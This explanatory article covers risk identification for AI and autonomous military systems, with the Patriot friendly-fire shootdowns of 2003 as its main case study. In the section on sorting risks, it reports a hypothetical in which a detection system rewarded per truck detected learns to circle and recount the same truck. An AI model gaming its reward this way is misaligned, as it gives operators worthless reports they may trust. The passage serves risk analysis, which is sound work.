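# Identifying the risks of AI and autonomous systems in military operations

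## What risk identification means for a military system that uses AI

Risk identification means listing, before anyone uses a system, what could go wrong with it, under which conditions, and who could notice in time. Engineers do this as part of system safety. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, describes the job as finding hazards and their causes, predicting how severe and how probable the harm would be, and then removing or reducing it. The US military's standard for this work, MIL-STD-882E, applies to software as well as hardware. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to defence purchasing, the assessment must include autonomy, artificial intelligence and unmanned systems. The usual product is a risk register, a table that lists each risk with its cause, consequence, evidence, safeguard and owner.

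Very different military systems may use AI, including missiles that pick their own targets, boats without crews, and decision-support systems, which are software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. In nearly every case, people and machines share the task and depend on each other, so the register has to describe a human-machine team and cover more than technical defects.

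### Hazard, failure mode and risk

For example, a small unarmed drone might fly along a road with a camera. Onboard software picks out vehicles in the video, labels each one and sends reports to an analyst, who passes the important ones to a commander.

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. MIL-STD-882E, as SEBoK quotes it, defines it as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" and then lists injuries and losses. On this stretch of road, the hazard might be that farm lorries and army lorries look much alike from above, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

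A failure mode is one particular way in which a part, a person or an exchange between them can go wrong. The drone's software might label a farm lorry as an army lorry. The analyst, with a long queue of reports, might forward the label without opening the picture. The radio link might drop, leaving the analyst's map showing the lorry where it stood ten minutes ago. Only the first of these is a fault in the AI. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets American policy on such weapons, also includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure. Any of the three failures in the drone example could end in misidentification, which means taking a civilian, a friendly force or a harmless object for a lawful target.

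Risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. Suppose the drone reports 200 vehicles a day and the software wrongly labels one in a hundred as military, producing two false reports a day. If the analyst catches nine out of ten, one false report reaches the commander every five days. If the analyst's workload then doubles and half the errors slip through, the commander gets one a day. The risk has risen fivefold, although the software's accuracy has not changed. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's. A tarpaulin that confuses the software may well confuse a tired analyst looking at the same picture.

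A military also has goals besides low risk. The directive calls for a low probability of unintended engagements but states that this does not mean never engaging targets. Leaving the drone on the ground has risks too, because someone may then have to judge the lorries from further away with worse information.

### Automation, autonomy and machine learning

Automation, autonomy and machine learning are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Automation means that a machine carries out a task by fixed steps, as when the drone holds its height. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) describes autonomy as the attribute of systems that can make decisions and act with little or no human intervention. The drone has some autonomy if it can choose a new route around a storm. Machine learning is a way of building software in which the system extracts patterns from examples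 supplied by developers instead of following a programmer's instructions. The drone's vehicle recogniser is built this way.

Each can exist without the others. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says it arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Homing on a radar signal does not require machine learning. The vehicle recogniser uses machine learning but can only send a report.

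An engineer listing the risks of a system with fixed rules can read each rule and look for the cases it leaves out. A learned model has no such rules to read, only millions or billions of numerical weights. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are significant and hard to trace. Testing can also take longer than building the next version, so even a careful risk register may describe software that the unit has already replaced.

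### What the human does

A person can approve each of the machine's actions (a human "in the loop"), supervise it and stop it if necessary ("on the loop"), or set its task in advance and let it run ("out of the loop").

The Pentagon's categories roughly follow these roles. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, so an operator who approves an attack may not be able to call it back. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised weapon is formally a type of autonomous weapon, but it is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

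These terms are not settled. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which prepares briefings for the US Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American definitions may change. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. In late September, after that deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the directive's review process as current.

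Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on orders as well as engineering. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on" the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. If so, a change of policy could turn the Altius from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one without any change to its hardware or software. A register therefore has to record the mode the unit will actually use.

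Risk identification also has to cover more than weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the camera drone, even though the drone's report may lead to a strike.

### Why the same system can be safe in one place and dangerous in another

The context of use is the mission, place, enemy, weather, pace, staffing and rules under which a unit uses a system. Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, shows how context matters with two targeting problems. A machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, because the two move differently, but it may do badly at telling an insurgent without a uniform from a local man who holds a gun to defend himself. Lewis concludes that a military should certify and use such a machine only where it can make the distinction, not that the machine is unfit to make engagement decisions.

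A system's operating envelope, or "operational design domain", is the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. The camera drone's envelope might be daylight, dry weather and open country. If the drone is used in a market town in winter, much of the test evidence no longer applies. The envelope usually covers the people using the system in less detail, which is a gap. An analyst who copes with one drone on a quiet road may not cope with four during an attack, even if every drone stays inside its technical limits.

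How much human control is desirable also depends on context, and more is not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. But unlike deciding who is in a lorry, a catapult launch is highly repeatable, and engineers know the right response.

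### Four recurring sources of trouble

**Cut or jammed communications.** Lewis observes that many operational problems begin with a breakdown in communication, but most do no damage because people keep talking and resolve the misunderstanding. When a machine is out of contact, people can't correct problems this way, and its operator can't override it. The machine then follows the lost-link behaviour its makers programmed, which may be to return, circle, land or carry on. None of these is safe everywhere, since landing, for example, would be dangerous over a motorway.

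**Distribution shift** is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. The model relies on patterns in its training data, and its output can be badly wrong where those patterns no longer hold. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of software trained on thousands of pictures of ships that still misses a ship when the weather changes. Puscas also describes a hypothetical surveillance drone that navigates by camera near a disputed border. Its vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and houses, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace, which the neighbour takes for a provocation. The example illustrates that a recognition error can be dangerous even when it doesn't involve a target. Puscas adds that some newer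 systems, including large language models, handle unfamiliar material better but introduce safety problems of their own.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) separates errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The drone's analyst makes an error of commission by forwarding a wrong label, and an error of omission by never looking at a stretch of road that produced no reports. Institutions can show the same bias. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people found mass theft easier to believe than a computer error.

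A long record of good performance makes this worse because operators become less vigilant. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Trainers hope for calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well the system performs in the current conditions.

An operator may trust a system the right amount and still be unable to intervene, for lack of time, information or authority. Puscas describes a fatal accident in 2018 involving a self-driving car with a safety driver. The designers had not built the car to alert the driver when its vision system struggled to identify a possible threat, or to detect that the driver was distracted. The drone's analyst may also be unable to intervene if they spot the wrong label a minute after sending it but have no authority to halt the strike that another office is now preparing.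 Kahn's complaint that a "human in the loop" offers a false sense of security applies most strongly to cases like these. A register that lists "operator can override" as a safeguard should also state how many seconds the operator has, what they will see in that time, and whose permission they need.

### One way to sort the list

Puscas divides the risks of AI technology into safety, security and human-machine interaction. Safety risks are unintended failures that come from how developers built the system. Security risks come from deliberate attacks on it. Interaction risks arise when people use the system badly, even if it works as designed. A separate group covers effects on relations between states, such as escalation.

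Distribution shift clearly belongs under safety, and automation bias and the powerless operator belong under interaction. Lost communications are harder to classify. Jamming is deliberate, but Puscas's security chapter is about attacks on AI systems themselves, such as copying a model by recording its answers to many inputs, and a hill can block a radio signal without any attack.

The scheme is useful because it adds entries that the four sources of trouble would not cover, such as model theft and badly specified goals. Puscas imagines a system that is rewarded for each military truck it detects and learns to circle a small area, detecting the same truck again and again. The count is worthless even though the link is sound, the scene is familiar and the operator is alert. The categories also overlap, as Puscas says, for instance when automation bias keeps an operator from noticing that a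 model has begun to fail. It is better to list an entry under both headings than to argue about which is correct.

### Why identification comes before mitigation

MIL-STD-882E puts the steps in a fixed order. According to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, engineers identify the hazards, then assess their severity and probability, and only then choose measures against them. Lewis illustrates why this order needs a rule with an example from an article on risk management by Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes. When Tony Hayward became chief executive of the oil company BP in 2007, he promised to make safety his top priority. His new rules included requiring employees to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and forbidding them to text while driving. Three years later, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. A US commission blamed management failures that had crippled people's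 ability to identify, evaluate, communicate and address the risks they faced.

The story of the lids shows that people can work sincerely and hard on safety and still fail to address the main danger. A drone unit could do the same by spending its whole budget on encrypting the video while one analyst handles four screens. There was nothing wrong with the lids themselves, and the story doesn't prove that they drew anyone's attention away from the rig. It is also easier to tell with hindsight.

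Lewis, who also sets out a framework for where such risks arise, thought in 2018 that public debate about military AI focused largely on machines that might destroy humanity and neglected training data, testing and operators' trust. Part of that ranking is now out of date, because Lewis set general AI aside partly on one researcher's estimate that it was 50 to 250 years away, and few people would now plan on that basis. A risk register should therefore date its order of priorities, as it does its other entries.

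Lewis is more convincing in arguing that the way to find the neglected risks is to study past incidents. In Afghanistan, analysts examined several hundred incidents to establish what was causing civilian casualties. Assessments of this kind showed that misidentification was behind civilian deaths more often than commanders had realized. They also showed that drones, in the conditions of that war, were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties.

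## Published checklists and the rules that call for them

CNA, the US Navy's research centre, has published two proposals for turning the findings from past incidents into something a planner can use before the next operation. Lewis's 2018 report sorts risks by the part of a military organisation that could control them. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions for engineers and commanders to answer before they hand a decision to a machine. American and British defence rules require officials to identify such risks but do not prescribe either list.

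### Where Lewis looks for risks

By the time someone fires a weapon, other people have shaped the decision. A commander has stated the aim, planners have chosen an area and a kind of target, and the rules of engagement have limited when troops may use force. Lewis groups all of this under operations. Institutional development is the work a military does beforehand, such as buying and testing equipment, writing doctrine and training people. Law and policy govern both. Assessment, the study of how operations turned out, is at the core because its findings can change any of the rest.

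Lewis concludes that "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon". That goes too far when a weapon has lost contact and can no longer receive an order to stop. The idea is still useful to someone drawing up a risk register, because it means the cause of a bad strike may lie years earlier, in an office the unit has never dealt with.

Standard military tests, for example, suit deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input. If a learned model keeps changing in service, it is no longer the system that passed the test.

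Training data can cause problems even earlier. Armed forces generate plenty of data but often fail to record or archive it, or they leave it in formats that software can't easily use, such as PowerPoint slides. The gaps may also skew the data. For example, a force that keeps video of its strikes but not of its uneventful patrols will train a model on an unrepresentative sample. Lewis notes that intelligence staff may have to collect material specifically to train models, and that checking it for bias is also a large job.

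Operators may have little contact with the machine once it is in use. A unit may keep a machine silent to hide it, so lost communication belongs in the register even where nobody expects jamming. Having nobody to correct or override the machine matters when its sensor readings conflict, and matters more when the readings match but are wrong, because the data then show no sign of a problem. Lewis proposes drawing on data from several systems. Three cameras in the same fog are not much better than one, so this helps only if the systems have different weaknesses.

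Operators can trust a system too little, too much, or for the wrong task. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes chose familiar equipment over better equipment, or did without. In 2003, a Patriot air-defence crew trusted the system too much, approving its mistaken recommendation and killing a US Navy pilot. People who don't understand a new system may also use it for something its designers never intended. Lewis recommends training that covers a system's limits as well as its uses, and the US Army began to give such training before deployment. Even so, people forgive each other's mistakes more readily than a machine's, so they may not use a machine that performs only as well as a person.

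### Moving decisions out of the heat of the moment

Lewis's main example of an organisation reducing a risk at several of these points is the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. Its commander, General Stanley McChrystal, recognised that civilian deaths were undermining the mission and issued guidance that put civilian protection first. Planners began placing snipers in key positions ahead of time, which reduced the need for artillery and bombs. Intelligence teams put more effort into learning what normal life looked like in a place, so that soldiers were less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat.

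The force killed or injured fewer civilians over time. According to Lewis, a key reason was that planners had moved some critical decisions earlier, so soldiers had fewer to make under pressure. This is plausible, but the force changed its guidance, planning and training together, and Lewis does not separate their effects.

The same approach could work for a machine. A planner who knows that a drone's software confuses farm lorries with army lorries could restrict the drone to a road closed to civilian traffic, so that the analyst no longer has to tell the two apart in seconds. But the facts behind an early decision may have changed by the time anyone acts on it. An autonomous weapon is the extreme case, because people may make all their judgements about the target before launch.

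In Afghanistan, analysts repeated their assessments as the enemy's tactics and the environment changed. One of the resulting corrections to the force's tactical directive fixed a shortcoming that had remained through four earlier versions. The analysts would not have found it by writing a register once and filing it.

### Causes taken from accidents

In *AI Safety*, a plan for the US Navy, Lewis (2019) applied this method to autonomous systems by listing the common causes of past accidents. In cases of fratricide (attacks on one's own side), someone in the force usually knew the target was friendly, but the information did not reach the shooter. Sometimes the shooter misjudged their own position or did not know where friendly troops were. In other cases the identification equipment did not match the sensor, as when troops displayed an orange panel to someone looking through an infrared sight.

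Civilians died because they walked into the target area at the last minute, were inside a building where surveillance could not see them, or arrived as first responders after an initial strike. Sometimes a civilian crossed paths with a legitimate target and observers then followed the wrong person. Shooters also failed to wait for a safer moment, or to recognise that a place such as a medical facility was legally protected.

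Almost none of these causes requires AI, but most could also affect an autonomous system. A drone with an infrared camera may miss the orange panel just as a soldier does. An autonomous system might also remove some of the causes, for example by relaying the position of friendly troops to everyone who needs it. The plan also lists risks from the technology itself, including biased or unpredictable output and enemy tampering with training data.

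The plan also covers accidents in which people did not use the information they had. Lewis cites the collision between the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and a commercial ship, where the crew did not use the identity and position data that ships broadcast. An AI decision aid would not necessarily have helped, because the crew might have ignored that too. The plan therefore calls for regular experiments with people and machines together, and for detailed measurements instead of observers simply approving or disapproving.

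### The fears that Lewis ranked low

In 2018 Lewis also examined the fears that dominated public debate and judged that they carried little operational risk, which the report measures by outcomes such as civilian casualties and fratricide. The largest was that AI would destroy humanity. Lewis replied that this fear assumes general AI, which can solve many kinds of problems as a human brain does, whereas every system then in use was narrow. For example, AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, had beaten human champions but would have had to start from scratch on a board of a different size. Lewis quotes Elon Musk's opposing view that a government that waits to react will regulate too late.

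Events have supported Musk's side of that argument, though they do not prove that AI will destroy humanity. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and draft plans without separate training for each. According to Lewis, an American weapons programme took 91 months on average from the first analysis of requirements to the first available system. At that pace, a programme that began in August 2018, when Lewis's report appeared, would have delivered in March 2026. The delay matters because a risk that seemed remote when the programme began could be present by the time a unit received the equipment.

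The arrival of more general systems also weakens Lewis's answer to the fear that nobody would be accountable for a machine's mistakes, which the philosophers Matthias and Sparrow call a responsibility gap. Lewis argued that the gap arises only if general AI makes decisions with broad autonomy. Otherwise, investigators can work up the chain of command, and a decision-maker is responsible for any fault in the weapon that they could have anticipated. The requirement that the fault could have been anticipated is a weak point even for narrow systems, since Lewis lists unpredictability among the real risks. If nobody could have foreseen the fault, investigators may find no one to hold responsible.

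The dispute over whether machines can tell fighters from civilians is mostly about what standard they should meet. Sparrow wants perfection because we expect soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis points out that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen killed civilians by mistake, and prefers a test from the philosophers Simpson and Müller, which asks whether the machine poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. This standard is more useful for a risk register, but it requires someone to measure how often people make the same mistake in the same conditions, and few registers would have that figure.

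Lewis also discussed *Slaughterbots*, a film in which small armed drones hunt people down. Lewis replied that the film shows a regime attacking its own citizens, which falls outside the law of war, and that such attacks would already be illegal in an armed conflict. This reply is more about treaties than danger. But the film did lead Lewis to identify a practical risk. In "signature strikes" in Pakistan, American drones attacked people whose behaviour resembled that of militants, without knowing who they were, and some of the dead were hostages. A learned model could make the choice of targets even more opaque, so Lewis recommended a policy against using AI for such strikes.

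A weakness of the whole ranking is that any fear about future weapons will score low on a measure of operational outcomes, because weapons that nobody has fielded have caused no casualties. Lewis supports the ranking with arguments about technology and military procedure, but not with the kind of incident analysis that made the Afghan work convincing.

Lewis was right, however, that software for helping people choose targets deserved more attention. While diplomats debated lethal autonomous weapons, the United States was already using Project Maven, which scans drone video and suggests labels for what it shows. By 2026 the Pentagon was pushing to use AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran, according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

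### From 4,641 concerns to 565 questions

Stumborg and colleagues read almost 200 documents rather than studying incidents. They deliberately chose sources that disagree, including campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, governments with AI strategies, and officers who write targeting doctrine. They also covered self-driving cars, software that recommends parole, and facial recognition, which resembles targeting because it picks one person out of a group for further action.

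The team entered all 4,641 concerns in a spreadsheet. Many were duplicates because several analysts had worked in parallel, so the team searched for keywords and compared the matches by hand. It then deleted concerns that autonomy had not introduced, that were not legal or ethical, or that nobody could measure, test or act on. The team split entries that contained more than one thought, then grouped entries that seemed to belong together. These groups became the 13 headings. The team sent the result to specialists in the Defense Department, some of whom objected to questions that conflicted with their own organisation's position. The team kept those questions because the list was meant to include everyone's concerns.

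| Heading | What the questions are about |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Whether developers, commanders and operators use the same terms |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Who answers for each component at every moment |
| Degree of autonomy | Whether people can turn the autonomy up or down |
| Necessity of autonomy | Whether the advantage over an ordinary system justifies the risk |
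| Command and control | Losing, transferring and regaining control |
| Persons and objects protected from force | Civilians, medical staff, surrendering troops and protected sites |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Where the data, software and hardware came from |
| Operational audit logs | What the system and its operators did during a mission |
| Human-machine teaming | What people and machines tell each other, and when |
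| Test and evaluation adequacy | Whether the tests resembled real use |
| Training and education | Whether users understand the system's limits |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Whether earlier assumptions still hold later or further away |
| Civil and natural rights | Bias, privacy and the chance to challenge a decision |

The deletions limit what the list can do. Out-of-date intelligence is a hazard for any weapon, so a concern about it could fail the team's first test, even though a fast machine might act on bad intelligence before anyone checks it. Stumborg and colleagues say they aimed to cover legal and ethical risks and leave technical and operational ones to existing procedures. Two years earlier, Lewis had complained that safety "can appear to be the forgotten stepchild of ethics" in military discussions of AI. A unit that treated the 565 questions as its whole risk register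 would have the same problem. It would still need an ordinary safety assessment, and someone would have to examine how old hazards combine with the new machines.

### What the questions are like to use

The questions refer to an IAS, or intelligent autonomous system, which can be a vehicle or just software. One question under command and control is "Can the IAS determine when command and control has been transferred?" Another is "Can the IAS notify the commander when it alters its operating code?" A group of questions covers whether an IAS that loses contact can carry on with its last order, hold its position, return to base, send an emergency message or destroy itself.

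The teaming questions include "Can the IAS detect human user complacency?" and whether the operator can switch the system off if it raises too many false alarms. Under mission duration, Stumborg and colleagues ask about a target that moves out of the area where an operator verified it: "can the IAS still engage, or does it immediately cease action?" They also ask whether the operator's choice of target expires after a set time. A time limit would address the weakness of making decisions early, because someone would have to look at the target again.

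To show how a commander should use the list, Stumborg and colleagues take the question "Can the IAS communicate system malfunctions to the human operator?" If the enemy, the weather or a tired operator could interrupt communication, the answer may be no, and the commander must then reduce the risk or accept it. The questions are therefore not requirements that every system must meet. Some describe abilities that would take years of basic research to develop, such as telling hostile intentions from harmless ones.

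Engineers can turn a question into a contract requirement by changing "Can the IAS" to "The IAS shall". This works well for recognising a Red Cross symbol, one of the team's own examples, but badly for other entries. One teaming question is whether the machine can detect that its operator is under too much stress and then make decisions alone that would normally need human oversight. Requiring the machine to do this would create a new hazard.

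Users also can't score the list by counting yes answers. Stumborg and colleagues suggest calling a system "traceable" if the engineer can answer yes to all 53 questions about pre-operational logs. But one of those questions is whether the system uses open-source training data of missing or suspect origin, and a yes to that indicates a problem. The team presented the list as a first draft, and such questions are easy to fix, but someone has to read every question to find them.

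### Why the questions have no ranking

Stumborg and colleagues refused to rank the questions by importance, mainly because importance depends on the operation. Whether a machine can recognise surrender matters a great deal in a town full of infantry but very little against incoming missiles. They also rejected ranking the questions by how often each concern appeared in the documents. Surrender came up in only two, while the four basic principles of the law of armed conflict appeared repeatedly because writers were copying the same source.

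The team sensibly declined to rate the risks by severity and probability, because nobody can do that for an operation that does not exist yet. But a commander with one hour gets no suggestion about where to begin, beyond the team's remark that threats to human health and safety come first.

A commander might reasonably object that a list this long will turn into paperwork. At one minute per question, it would take nearly nine and a half hours, before anyone looked anything up, and people under that kind of pressure tick boxes without thinking the questions through. Stumborg and colleagues agree that using every question every time would be impractical, so they expect users to select. A programme manager discards the questions that don't apply and divides the rest into essential and desirable requirements. Later, the commander's legal adviser, with help from technical staff, picks those that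 matter for a particular operation, ideally during long-range planning. This approach is modelled on an existing catalogue of military tasks, from which units already draw up shorter lists for their own missions.

Selecting questions shortens the checklist, but someone who has not thought of a danger is also likely to discard the question about it. For example, a planner who is sure that the enemy can't jam the radio will strike out the questions on lost contact, which the unit will need if the planner is wrong. A unit can reduce this risk by recording which questions it dropped, why, and who agreed. This adds paperwork, but a dozen struck-out questions with reasons would be more informative than 565 ticked ones.

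### What American and British rules require

Checklists have little force unless someone has to act on the answers. In the United States, the main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets requirements rather than banning particular weapons (Breaking Defense, 2023). Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and must be tested in realistic conditions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that the people who authorise or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

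Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The exemptions include some operator-supervised systems that defend occupied bases and crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack. Lewis in 2018 and Stumborg and colleagues in 2021 both wrote that no weapon had yet needed this review.

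The directive does help with the wording of a register. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the original 2012 definition of an unintended engagement, which covers damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, as well as unacceptable collateral damage. A strike on the right target can therefore count as a failure. Other terms are much vaguer. Stumborg and colleagues point out that nobody can measure "appropriate" or "realistic", and propose that the department define each such word as a set of questions from the list that a system must satisfy. For "realistic", these would include whether the tests pushed the system to its breaking point and whether the test operators were representative of the people who will use it.

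NOTUS points out that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. It also does not cover much of the software that finds and recommends targets. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

The 2023 text may soon change. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered an update in June 2026, also requires a review every year after that, CSIS reports. Some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken safety procedures and human involvement, according to NOTUS. A register should give the date of the version of the directive it cites, because an exemption or a review requirement could change while a system is still in development.

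Britain's counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The version the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 requires project teams to assess ethical risks and apply the ministry's five principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for ensuring this happens. JSP 936 covers AI throughout British defence, not only in weapons, so it would apply to the unarmed camera drone, which falls outside the American directive.

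## Air-defence crews: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

Identifying a risk does little good if nobody tells the people who will face it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army tests had shown that the Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, sometimes mistook one kind of target for another. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) found that software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem and that crews' training did not cover it. During the invasion, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

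A Patriot radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies them by their flight path and other characteristics. One of these is whether the object responds to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer can launch a missile unless an operator stops it.

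### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

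The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

IFF should have corrected the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted version, was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely caused by a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The aircrew could not follow the procedures for flying without IFF because they did not know theirs had failed. All coalition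 aircraft also used an unencrypted version, Mode 1, which might have served as a backup, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery. The board counted this as a contributory factor. If the whole transponder had lost power, however, Mode 1 would have failed too.

The battery also had little information from other units. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had. The poor connection may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. The planners who wrote the route home had not taken account of where the Patriots were or where they could fire.

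The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats, but not the particular threats from Iraq or how to spot a false alarm. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules among the causes. The Register (2004) quoted a harsher description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", while the board called the crew fully trained. Both descriptions could be true, because a crew can complete its training without practising how to respond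 to a false alarm.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the other Patriot crew thought they were facing the night before. Fox News, citing a Central Command statement, reported that the missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system, so the misidentification that led to the firing came from the aircraft's side.

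What the Patriot crew saw is less clear. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, but this is weak evidence. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the pilot had done the right thing. Coyle expected investigators to look at the automated mode, in which the radar may lock on without an operator.

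Pilots already knew about the danger. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy named Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last email home. On 2 April, White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot shot down his jet near Karbala, killing him.

The Patriot had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery notified the Information Coordination Center, its air-defence headquarters, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track, according to a 2004 news story reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The headquarters' designation may not have been an independent check. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track", the path of a ballistic missile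 that did not exist. A headquarters that receives such a track may only repeat the error.

According to Lewis's 2019 study, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the operator approved the launch "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no decision time for this crew or the one that locked on to the F-16, and its full report is secret. The Tornado's crew died partly because a battery was cut off from its headquarters. In White's case, the battery was connected to headquarters, but the wrong classification was passed over the link. A register that lists "contact with headquarters" as a safeguard should therefore also state what information headquarters has that the battery lacks.

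### How the causes combined

The Patriots were in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and that none of these missiles caused damage or deaths.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Some 60 Patriot units were deployed, and they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. The board described the system's operation as largely automatic. That suits a heavy missile attack, when the crew has no time to examine every track, but in Iraq the attacks were light and many friendly aircraft were flying.

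The safeguards also depended on one another. Broad criteria for classifying missiles are tolerable if friendly aircraft reliably answer IFF, but IFF Mode 4 performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. A crew with a good view of the airspace might still recognise a friendly aircraft that fails to answer, but Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships did not share and match their tracks in the way people tended to assume. That left the crew's judgement as the last safeguard, and the army had trained crews to trust the software.

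Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied how this attitude had developed. Patriots had seemed successful against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Training consisted largely of drills, which made crews good at routines but gave them little practice in solving unfamiliar problems. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

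Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against blaming the crews too much, since they did what the army had taught them. As engineers automated more of the Patriot, its operators gradually became supervisors, but the army did not change its training and staffing to match.

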